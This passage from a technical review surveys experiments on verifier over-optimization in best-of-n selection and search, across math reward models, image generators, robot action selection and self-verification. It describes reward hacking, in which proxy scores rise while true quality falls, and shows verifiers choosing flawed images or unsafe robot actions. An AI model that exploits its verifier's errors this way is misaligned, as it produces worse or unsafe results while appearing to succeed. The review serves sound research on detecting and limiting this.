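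Pessimism worked as intended with the weakest verifier. It turned Mistral-7B's 20% loss on MATH into a 10% gain, and accuracy hardly fell as n grew. Accuracy still dipped slightly when $\beta$, the parameter that controls how pessimistic the algorithm is, was low. At those settings the algorithm sometimes accepted no candidate, and in these experiments it then used the best-of-n choice.

But with the two largest reward models, best-of-n scored higher than pessimism in 14 of 22 combinations, even though the comparison used the best $\beta$ for pessimism and did not tune n. Many of these differences were within the noise, but the gap of about ten points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K was not. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong scoring favours best-of-n, because their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that case. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage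 when the true score also covers the quality of a proof.

A simpler explanation for the ten-point gap may be that every value of $\beta$ tested was too large for a verifier as good as ArmoRM. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the algorithm accepts only the candidates with the highest proxy scores, so it behaves almost exactly like best-of-n. A tuned version should therefore never trail best-of-n by much.

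### Planted errors and trained proxies

A reward model's mistakes are hard to separate from everything else that varies between tasks, so Khalaf and colleagues introduced mistakes deliberately. They had a small Pythia language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and treated the scores from an existing reward model for summaries as the true scores. They then created a proxy score that matched the true score except among the best summaries, where they reversed the order so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. The reversal covered the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of summaries, depending on the run.

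The true score rose and then fell as n increased, as expected with a verifier that is reliable except at the highest scores. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n (which picks at random but favours high scores) at its best temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about 50 candidates onward.

The 10% figure refers to a "calibrated" reward, which is the chance that the selected summary's true score exceeds a random summary's by at least a tenth. It does not directly mean that the selected summaries were 10% better. Finding the best temperature also required the true scores, which were available here by construction. The planted fault is milder than the one in the worked example from the proofs, where the top 5% were worthless. Here, the summary with the highest proxy score only just falls within the reversed group, so it is still better than about 95% of the pool.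 The experiment confirms that errors confined to a small top slice are enough to bend the curve, but it does not measure how large such errors are in real reward models.

The second experiment from Khalaf and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the errors arise from training. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model that others had trained on human preferences. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for methods that learn from human feedback. For each of 1,000 prompts, an existing collection provided 12,600 responses generated by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxies were Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. Half of the training sets had clean labels, and the other half had 25% random label noise to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With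 four random seeds for each setting, this made 32 proxies.

With some proxies, the true score followed the familiar rise and fall as n grew. This pattern appeared even with clean labels, but it was stronger with noisy ones and easier to see when the proxy had learned from fewer comparisons. With other proxies, the true score fell as soon as a second candidate was added, in which case the best policy is to ignore the proxy and pick at random. In a few runs, the true score fell or stayed flat over most of the range and then rose at large n. Khalaf and colleagues do not explain this last pattern.

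The weaker rise and fall at 80,000 comparisons does not show that more data makes a proxy safe. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large training set the errors may surface early, so that the true score declines at once without rising first. This is a guess, and it would be an odd effect of extra training data. With proxies this small, we may learn little from the comparison except that identical training recipes can produce quite different curves.

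In the runs that rose and then fell as n increased, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached roughly the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost flat. It therefore mainly protects against choosing too large an n, and offers little benefit when the right n is already known.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues wanted their method, caution, to beat best-of-n at its peak as well as prevent the decline. The results with ArmoRM partly support their complaint that inference-time pessimism is too conservative, although a smaller $\beta$ might have addressed this. Huang and colleagues concede that their algorithm may be too conservative when a verifier already underrates responses.

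Caution lowers a response's proxy score when a predictor network fails to reproduce the activations that the response produces in the reward model. In these tests, the activations came from an early part of the reward model, and the predictor learned from up to 5,000 ordinary responses that the generator wrote to GSM8K training problems. Training the predictor required no correctness labels.

The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The main verifier was a reward model also called OASST, but with a different architecture from the one in the earlier tests. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at 512 candidates. "Penalty only" means choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score.

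| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with caution | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised peak accuracy by about three percentage points. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with caution as improving monotonically with n, which doesn't quite fit the drop from 82.6% to 81.1%. The 15.5% improvement they report compares caution's peak with the reward model's final accuracy. At 512 candidates for both, the difference is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%, which is still large for a method that adds little computation.

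The last column is more puzzling because a rule that doesn't assess whether a response is good beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, and beat the combination on the two harder ones. Those two are MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The predictor was not trained on either. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model's spurious preferences dominate on problems much harder than those it was trained on, while familiarity remains a safe basis for choosing responses.

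Much of the effect may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer after a row of hash marks, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out responses that ignore this instruction. One of their examples, a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry, lacked the required ending. It ranked first of 1,000 by reward alone and 996th with the penalty. A response counts as wrong if the grader cannot find its answer, however good the reasoning. This would help explain the 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, where many questions offer only a few options and random guessing should do much better. A verifier that prefers badly formatted responses is still over-optimized for the purposes of this benchmark, but a simple format check might have recovered much of the loss. Recovering it that way would provide little evidence about whether caution can catch a well-formatted wrong answer.

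A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but selected responses slightly less well, because it also predicted unusual responses well and so failed to flag them. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network, as in the older exploration technique that inspired caution, removed most of the benefit. With this change, the best accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Yu and colleagues also compared caution with inference-time pessimism, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson on GSM8K, and report that caution limited the decline more than the other methods did.

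### Averages over many problems

A benchmark's average accuracy can keep rising while accuracy on some of its problems collapses, as Yano and colleagues show most clearly. They used a public collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, a set of formal proofs called MiniF2F and the programming benchmark CodeContests. The verifiers were six recent reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all ranked near the top of a reward-model leaderboard.

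For the four reward models with full tables, accuracy over the whole collection rose with every doubling from 32 to 8,192 candidates, but it fell sharply on the part of the collection where Yano and colleagues had identified over-optimization.

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Over-optimized part, n = 32 | Over-optimized part, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
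| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Yano and colleagues don't name the benchmarks in the over-optimized group, so their results don't show which datasets are safe. They plot three settings separately: Pythia-12B on MATH, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and GSM8K. In some of these, accuracy levelled off or fell, depending on the reward model. The decline in the table is also steep partly because the group was chosen for falling accuracy, and some of those falls were due to chance in the pool of responses.

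The rise in the overall average is harder to reconcile with the same paper's theory. In about 71% of problem instances, correct answers had a higher average score and wrong answers had a wider spread of scores, which are the Gaussian model's conditions for an eventual decline. If the model were a good guide at these sample sizes, one might expect the average to have started falling well before 8,192 samples.

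There are at least two possible explanations. On many problems, the predicted turning point may lie far beyond any n in the experiment. Spread may also be the wrong thing to measure. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail toward low scores than toward high ones for all six reward models. Very low scores widen the spread, but best-of-n never selects the answers that receive them. The 71% is therefore probably a large overestimate of how often more sampling does real harm.

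Stopping early, using the rule that estimates the turning point from the scores alone, helped only a little where help was most needed. With the smallest Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 candidates, it raised accuracy on the over-optimized part from 3.7% to 7.9%, half of the 15.8% reached with 32 candidates. It also reduced sampling by 28% with almost no loss in overall accuracy, which may be a better reason to use it.

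### Whether stronger verifiers would behave the same way

None of the verifiers in these four studies has more than about 8 billion parameters, and some are far smaller than the generators they judge. The tests with OASST and ArmoRM suggest that smaller verifiers are more prone to over-optimization, but those two models also differ in training data and methods. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent over-optimization. Of the six reward models that Yano and colleagues tested, the 8-billion-parameter RAMO showed it most often, while the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model had the mildest decline in the table.

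Accuracy can also fall at large n with recently trained reward models. Yu and colleagues found this on GSM8K with two Skywork models from 2025, which have about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. With larger models from the same series, the overall average on the mixed collection kept rising up to 8,192 candidates. This comparison is loose because the generators and problems differed, but it fits the view that a better verifier delays the decline to larger n without necessarily preventing it.

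The size of the losses in these experiments is a poor guide to how frontier models would perform. An eight-point drop on grade-school arithmetic with a weak reward model is almost no evidence of how well a current system would choose among 500 of its own proofs. A stronger verifier should catch more errors, but a stronger generator will also write wrong answers that are harder to catch, and these experiments rarely vary the two together. The warning about measurement probably does apply to frontier models. A verifier can improve a benchmark's average at every n while doing steadily worse on an identifiable part of the problems.

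Extending these results to self-verification is an even larger step, because all of these verifiers are separate reward models. A model that judges its own answers might do worse, since the misconception that produced a wrong answer could also lead it to approve that answer. It might also do better, because Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to unfamiliar responses, and a model's own outputs should be familiar to it. A direct test would keep the candidates fixed and change only the scorer, as Huang and colleagues did with their four reward models, but add the generator itself as a fifth scorer.

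## Search experiments with image generators and robots

The language-model experiments all selected from finished responses. Image generators and robots also allow search, in which the verifier's scores determine where to search next.

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains. If the steps add no randomness, the starting noise determines the picture, so searching for a better picture means searching for better starting noise. The simplest method Ma and colleagues tested, random search, is best-of-n with n different starting noises. They also tested local search, which improves a single starting noise in small steps.

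### Inception Score and FID

Ma and colleagues began with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and a generator called SiT-XL that produces an image of a requested class. They judged the results by two standard measures that both use an image classifier called Inception.

The Inception Score is high when the classifier recognizes each image with confidence. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to class $y$ for image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of these probabilities over the whole set of images, then

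$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

The score is also higher for a set that covers many classes, but it doesn't measure variety within a class. A generator that memorized one clear photograph per class could reach the maximum of 1,000.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how close the generated images are to real ones as a set. It takes the features that the classifier computes for every image, summarizes each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and compares the two:

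$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu-\mu_{\text{real}}\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma_{\text{real}}-2(\Sigma\,\Sigma_{\text{real}})^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. The covariance describes how much the images differ from one another, so FID gets worse when a set loses variety, even if every image in it looks real.

### Selecting ImageNet pictures

Ma and colleagues first used the two evaluation measures themselves as verifiers, to see how much search could achieve at best. Both improved substantially when the search selected for them. The researchers point out that no real system would have such a verifier, but the test showed that better starting noises exist and that random search can find them.

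They then switched to two more realistic verifiers. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and DINO is an image model to which its developers added a classifier. Each picked the image that scored highest for the requested class. The Inception Score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but FID began to worsen past a certain point. The individual images were improving while the set became more uniform. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose, while recall, the share of real images that the generated set comes close to, fell. The Inception Score and FID also diverged in an energy-based image model.

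Ma and colleagues blame the loss of variety on both the verifiers and the search method. CLIP and DINO score one image at a time, so they cannot reward variety. Random search can draw from the entire noise space, so it quickly converges on the type of image the verifier scores highest.

This loss of variety is a different problem from the adversarial samples in the earlier experiments. Even if a verifier judged perfectly how recognizable a husky is, best-of-n would still return the most typical husky every time, and FID would still worsen. Ma and colleagues think the loss of variety worsened FID more than any overfitting to the verifiers' quirks did. The ImageNet result is therefore rather weak evidence that verifiers make exploitable mistakes. A self-verifying model that scored each image separately could also lose variety this way without making any errors.

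Local search reduced the problem. One version, zero-order search, keeps each image near its own random starting point, so the set retains more of its variety. Trying four neighbouring noises per step was about enough. A related method adds fresh noise partway through generation and keeps the most promising continuations. With both methods, the Inception Score still rose and FID worsened less. When Ma and colleagues used larger steps in zero-order search, the Inception Score rose higher, but FID started to rise again after about 1,000 runs of the network. This fits their explanation, although it also suggests that local search helps partly by optimizing less.

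One verifier came close to self-verification. Near the end of generation, while some noise remains, a diffusion model already predicts the finished image. The verifier used CLIP or DINO features to compare this prediction with the final image, and gave higher scores to images that were more similar to their predictions. It needed no class label, and it worked well on ImageNet, where similarity correlated strongly with the classifiers' scores. With a large text-to-image model, the correlation was much weaker and selection had little effect. High similarity may indicate that an image is clean, but the image can still fail to match the prompt.

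### Selecting pictures for a written prompt

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion model, and DrawBench, a varied set of 200 prompts. They compared three verifiers. The aesthetic predictor rates visual appeal without using the prompt, CLIPScore measures how well an image matches the prompt, and ImageReward, trained on people's ratings and rankings of images, covers both. They also built an ensemble that picks the candidate with the best average rank across the three scores. As a separate judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the selected images from 0 to 100 on five aspects, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

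The table shows the results of random search with 96 candidates per prompt.

| Verifier used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

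Selecting for aesthetics made the images match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting for CLIPScore made them slightly less attractive. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, but the losses were only 2 to 3%, and the overall grade rose in every row. They explain that search leaves the generator unchanged, so the selected images are still ones it would ordinarily produce. They contrast this with earlier work by Clark and colleagues, in which heavy fine-tuning on the same kinds of reward could make a generator produce only one high-scoring type of image. None of these tests included an attacker who altered prompts or images to mislead a verifier.

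Ma and colleagues break down the overall grade only for the ensemble. More than two thirds of the ensemble's gain at 64 candidates came from originality and emotional resonance, and consistency didn't change. A judge that grades striking pictures highly may reward some of the same qualities as the aesthetic predictor, so the rise from 84.29 to 86.04 doesn't establish that people would find the images better overall.

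Selecting for aesthetics did more harm on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that measures whether an image contains what the prompt describes. With 64 candidates, the texture score fell from 0.629 to 0.583, about 7%. Scores for colour, shape, number and complex scenes fell by less, and the score for spatial relations rose slightly. These drops suggest that the more attractive candidates tended to be less faithful to the prompt, since a verifier that ignores the prompt might otherwise leave the scores unchanged on average. This fits Ma and colleagues' remark that the predictor favours highly stylized images.

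The ensemble gave the best overall grade on DrawBench, but ImageReward alone beat it in all six categories of T2I-CompBench. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which has a third of the weight in the ensemble and doesn't help on this benchmark. Averaging several verifiers can cancel out their biases, but only if each measures something relevant.

Local search did not help on DrawBench either. Random search earned a higher overall grade than both local methods with each of the four verifiers. DrawBench images are graded individually, so a loss of variety would not lower the grade.

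### Other generators and stronger verifiers

Similar losses appear with an autoregressive image generator. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) used Infinity, a 2-billion-parameter model that builds an image in 13 passes from coarse to fine. On DrawBench, choosing the image with the highest aesthetic score out of 390 raised that score from 6.06 to 7.19, but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67 and ImageReward from 0.94 to 0.87.

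Riise and colleagues also tried beam search, which after each pass keeps the few partial images whose completed versions score best. When they optimized for aesthetics using the same number of images, beam search raised the aesthetic score further, to 7.75, while CLIPScore stayed at 0.67. Most of the drop in CLIPScore had already occurred in random search with 54 candidates, where it was 0.68. Optimizing the proxy score much harder therefore lowered CLIPScore little further, whereas in the worked example the true score eventually falls to 0.

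For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the aesthetic predictor chose an attractive image with no ring. The other verifiers chose images that matched the prompt but had badly drawn hands. The choice of verifier mattered most for spatial relations. Picking the best of 195 images with ImageReward raised the spatial score on an updated version of T2I-CompBench only from 0.26 to 0.27. LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts, raised it to 0.36 but took 20 times as long per image.

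The time spent on the verifier complicates the case for local search, because comparisons usually ignore it and count only runs of the generator. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every method the same running time. In its tests with three generators and three benchmarks, plain best-of-n beat zero-order search and two tree-search methods on average. Methods that use the verifier more often have time to try fewer images. The paper's own method tries even more images by generating many quick drafts, then picks one and finishes only that one at full quality.

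They also give a clear case of a bad image with a top score. The prompt was "a plate without a banana but with two apples". ImageReward, used as the verifier, selected an image with a banana in it. When ImageReward scored the images selected by several verifiers, it gave this one by far the highest score. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a verifier's own score is poor evidence that selection worked.

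Across many prompts, the average ImageReward score of the selected images rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, then barely changed for the rest of the five-minute budget. Rawal and colleagues suspect that ImageReward converges on a narrow style and then no longer distinguishes between candidates. General vision-language models gave smaller gains, of 6 to 14%, but on every measure tested.

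When one of those models graded images from 1 to 10, candidates tied for the top grade on more than 80% of prompts, and at least 20 shared it on about 30%. Selection among the tied images was effectively random, so extra candidates could not raise the expected quality of the chosen image above the average for top-graded images, as Iyengar's formula predicts. Rawal and colleagues got better results when they used the grades only to discard weak candidates and then had the model compare the remaining images in pairs.

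### Following the verifier's gradient

Search can also follow the verifier's gradient, the direction that raises the score fastest. When Ma and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, it had no clear advantage over zero-order search using the same amount of compute. Others have taken the approach further and got worse results.

Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) works this way. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used it to maximize an aesthetic score on a prompt for a fly, and it produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. When the target was darkness, it produced almost completely black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt. The darkness result reflects a badly chosen goal, since a black picture really is dark. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes something closer to an adversarial sample. Over 30 steps of DNO against PickScore, a model of human preferences, the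 images filled with unnatural fine-grained noise and visibly degraded while their scores rose.

Zhai and colleagues argue that gradient search is more prone to such failures than best-of-n, because it can reach images that the generator would almost never produce by itself. This is plausible, and the proofs about best-of-n point the same way, but their experiments compare only methods that optimize noise. They also prove that two starting noises can be close together and still lead to very different images. Keeping the search near its starting point, as DNO tries to do, is therefore no guarantee. Their remedy penalizes changes in the distribution of output images instead:

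$$-r(x_0,c)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid z,c)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_0\mid z_0,c)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the proxy score of image $x_0$ for prompt $c$, $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ is the optimized noise, and a larger $\beta$ means more caution. The method minimizes this sum with an approximate KL term. Human judges preferred its images in about 80% of direct comparisons with methods such as DNO, even though its proxy scores were lower.

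Another remedy is to split the verifier's work between two networks. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one image classifier to supply the gradient, another to pick the best result, and a third to measure accuracy. With eight candidates, accuracy rose from 35.8% when a single classifier filled the first two roles to 49.2% when they were split, and FID improved from 155.7 to 127.8. A second classifier is less likely to misjudge an image that has drifted toward the first one's errors. The test averaged over only two classes, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others. An energy-based model that starts from several points and keeps the lowest-energy result uses one function in both roles, the arrangement that did worse in this test.

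### Choosing a robot's next movement

In robotics, a verifier may have to judge an action before anyone knows what the action will do. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied this in simulation, with a model called π0.5 that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They used 60 tasks from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which the robot must handle objects without touching obstacles or simulated human hands. The procedure was:

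1. The model proposes N short action sequences for the current scene.
2. The verifier runs each one in a physics simulator for five control steps to predict its trajectory.
3. It gives each trajectory a safety score from −1 to 0, based on predicted violations, and a task score from −1 to 1 for progress toward the goal. The proxy reward is the average of the two.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest proxy reward for five steps, then the process starts again.

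Khattar and colleagues added errors to the verifier's simulator while leaving the robot's actual world unchanged. In some runs, they added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They then rescored each chosen action in the accurate simulator to get its clean reward. A "perfect" verifier chose actions directly by clean reward.

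The proxy and clean rewards diverged most clearly in an apple-placing task with noise in the predicted positions. Between 5 and 50 candidates, the proxy reward of the chosen actions kept rising while their clean reward fell. This was one task with ten episodes per setting. In a similar task with a frying pan, increasing the candidates from 5 to 75 raised the proxy reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the clean reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the frying-pan task with the noisy verifier, but always did with the perfect one.

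Moving the gripper 8 centimetres closer to an object earned full marks for approaching it, so 10 centimetres of noise could easily outweigh any real progress in five steps. The candidate with the most favourable error therefore usually scored highest. Because these errors were unrelated to the quality of the action, selection should have performed about as well as a random choice, and over all 60 tasks it did. With 75 candidates, the robot finished 44.5% of episodes safely, compared with 43.8% when it took the model's first proposal. Learned verifiers may err more on some kinds of attempt than on others. Khattar and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which a visual critic scored some attempts on the wrong object above real successes.

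The table shows what happened when the robot carried out the chosen actions from start to finish.

| Tasks and verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, average of the three planted errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
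| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too unresponsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

On average, a faulty verifier was still slightly better than none. Khattar and colleagues chose the last three rows after seeing the results because those rows showed the problem most strongly. The soda and banana rows have only ten episodes per setting. The human-safety result held up with 18 repetitions per task instead of ten, but the proxy reward in that group also fell as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, so the result doesn't fit the usual pattern of over-optimization.

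The perfect verifier's safe completion rate reached only about 50% with five candidates and did not improve with more. This is because the verifier was perfect only at predicting the next five steps, and an action can look good over five steps but still lead to a dead end.

To find out where the unsafe actions came from, Khattar and colleagues reused saved decisions from the noisy runs and applied a stricter rule that discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, then took the one with the best task score. Out of at most 16,000 decisions, the number in which this rule selected an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. These mistakes were rare, but a larger pool contained more actions that wrongly looked safe, and a filter based on the same predictions could not remove them.

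Soft best-of-n helped somewhat. With 75 candidates and the best of the settings tried, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too unresponsive, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive. Violations fell in both cases. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one percentage point. Surprisingly, 53.0% and 52.2% are both above the 49.8% that the perfect verifier reached with ordinary best-of-n. With 600 episodes per setting, this could be chance, but softer selection may also have compensated for the short-sighted scoring rule. If so, some of the gain did not come from avoiding the planted errors.

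Reweighting the safety and task scores was less reliable. Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights for each type of error, using the clean rewards of saved candidates. With an overly responsive arm, the robot safely finished 43 of 50 episodes on the hardest human-safety tasks, compared with 34 for soft best-of-n with the original weights. When the arm was too unresponsive, the new weights reduced safe completion over the held-out tasks from 54.2% to 48.8%. For noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero, which increased both the number of safe completions and the number of episodes with a violation.

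## Experiments in which a model judges its own answers without special training

Nearly all the verifiers so far were separate models. When a model judges its own answers, whatever led it to a wrong answer can also lead it to judge that answer correct. If a model learned the wrong date for a treaty in training, it will give that date and probably miss the error when it checks. The bounds of Huang and colleagues are the same for a self-verifier as for any other verifier with the same average error, so in practice it matters which answers the self-verifier misjudges.

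### What shared errors cost

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier gives the right verdict on 80 of those 100 answers. The verifier's usefulness still depends on whether its 20 mistakes fall on the same questions as the model's.

| Errors of generator and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
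| Unrelated | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 94% |
| Partly shared (correlation 0.5) | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 86% |
| Identical (correlation 1) | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |

Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 80% to 94% when the verifier's errors are unrelated to the generator's. If their errors are identical, the verifier accepts every answer and accuracy stays at 80%, even though its verdicts are equally accurate on average in both cases.

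Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement the verifier gain, which here is 14, 6 or 0 percentage points. They had 12 language models judge their own and one another's answers. The gain calculated from a single round of verdicts predicted well how much accuracy rose when a system drew up to ten answers, stopping once the verifier accepted one.

### Evidence that models favour their own mistakes

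The most direct measurement comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five datasets and then judged its own answers without seeing the earlier conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

This could simply mean that the models were lenient judges. To test this, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six without revealing which model had written them. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of other models' mistakes would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

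When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they still reached the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time, so false acceptance was probably not just a tendency to agree with whatever was in the prompt. Medical images may be especially hard, though. In five of the models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones.

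In other self-verification failures, the model has the knowledge to catch an error but doesn't use it while continuing its own text. A fresh context can help with these failures. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often left errors uncorrected in their own output that they could correct in text given to them from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%.

A high rate of false acceptance doesn't prove that a verifier shares the generator's errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a strong generator's mistakes are subtle, so even a verifier with unrelated errors will miss more of them. Similarly, all three strong models that *Hard2Verify* tested on mathematics caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but this may be partly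 because those errors were subtle.

Using a different model as the verifier reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't eliminate it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors.

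### Early failures and what later models changed

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues (not the group behind the best-of-n proofs) reported that asking language models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback made them less accurate. Stechly and colleagues' 2024 experiments with GPT-4 on puzzles and planning had similar results. *Hard2Verify* cites both groups as finding that models had difficulty correcting their own mistakes on hard reasoning problems.

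Those experiments predate the widespread use of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering and often check their work along the way. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

A separate self-check seems to help less when a model already checks its work spontaneously. Lu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks and found that the verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. For the newer reasoning models, the gain from self-verification was close to zero. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after reasoning training,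 the training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at judging answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that models favour solutions that resemble their own. In the study's data, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were similar to the verifiers' own. The second is that the reasoning model has already checked its answer, so the remaining mistakes are ones it missed the first time. If the second explanation accounts for most of the effect, a small gain from self-verification doesn't show that a model is bad at checking, because checking has already raised its accuracy as a generator.

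Gains also varied by type of task, and were larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact. Unlike checking a Sudoku grid, checking a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question did.

### Self-verification as a confidence signal

A model's verdict can also help decide when to withhold an answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were multiple-choice and came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

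Each model first chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token. In a second prompt, Phalod asked the same model whether that answer was correct and took the probability that the next token was "True" as the confidence score. Phalod compared this score with two measures that need no second prompt, one based on the average of the chosen option's token log-probabilities and the other on their sum.

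The table gives each measure's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Model | ARC, average | ARC, self-check | ARC, sum | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, self-check | TruthfulQA, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
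| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, self-verification improved on the average log-probability by about 0.21 for Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B and by 0.33 for Qwen-7B. These gains look large partly because the average was barely better than chance, and the gains over the summed log-probability were only 0.07 to 0.13. The signal was still useful for Qwen-7B. When it answered only the half of the questions on which the self-check was most confident, its error rate was 12.1%, compared with 14.8% when the half was chosen by the sum and 36.2% when it was chosen by the average.

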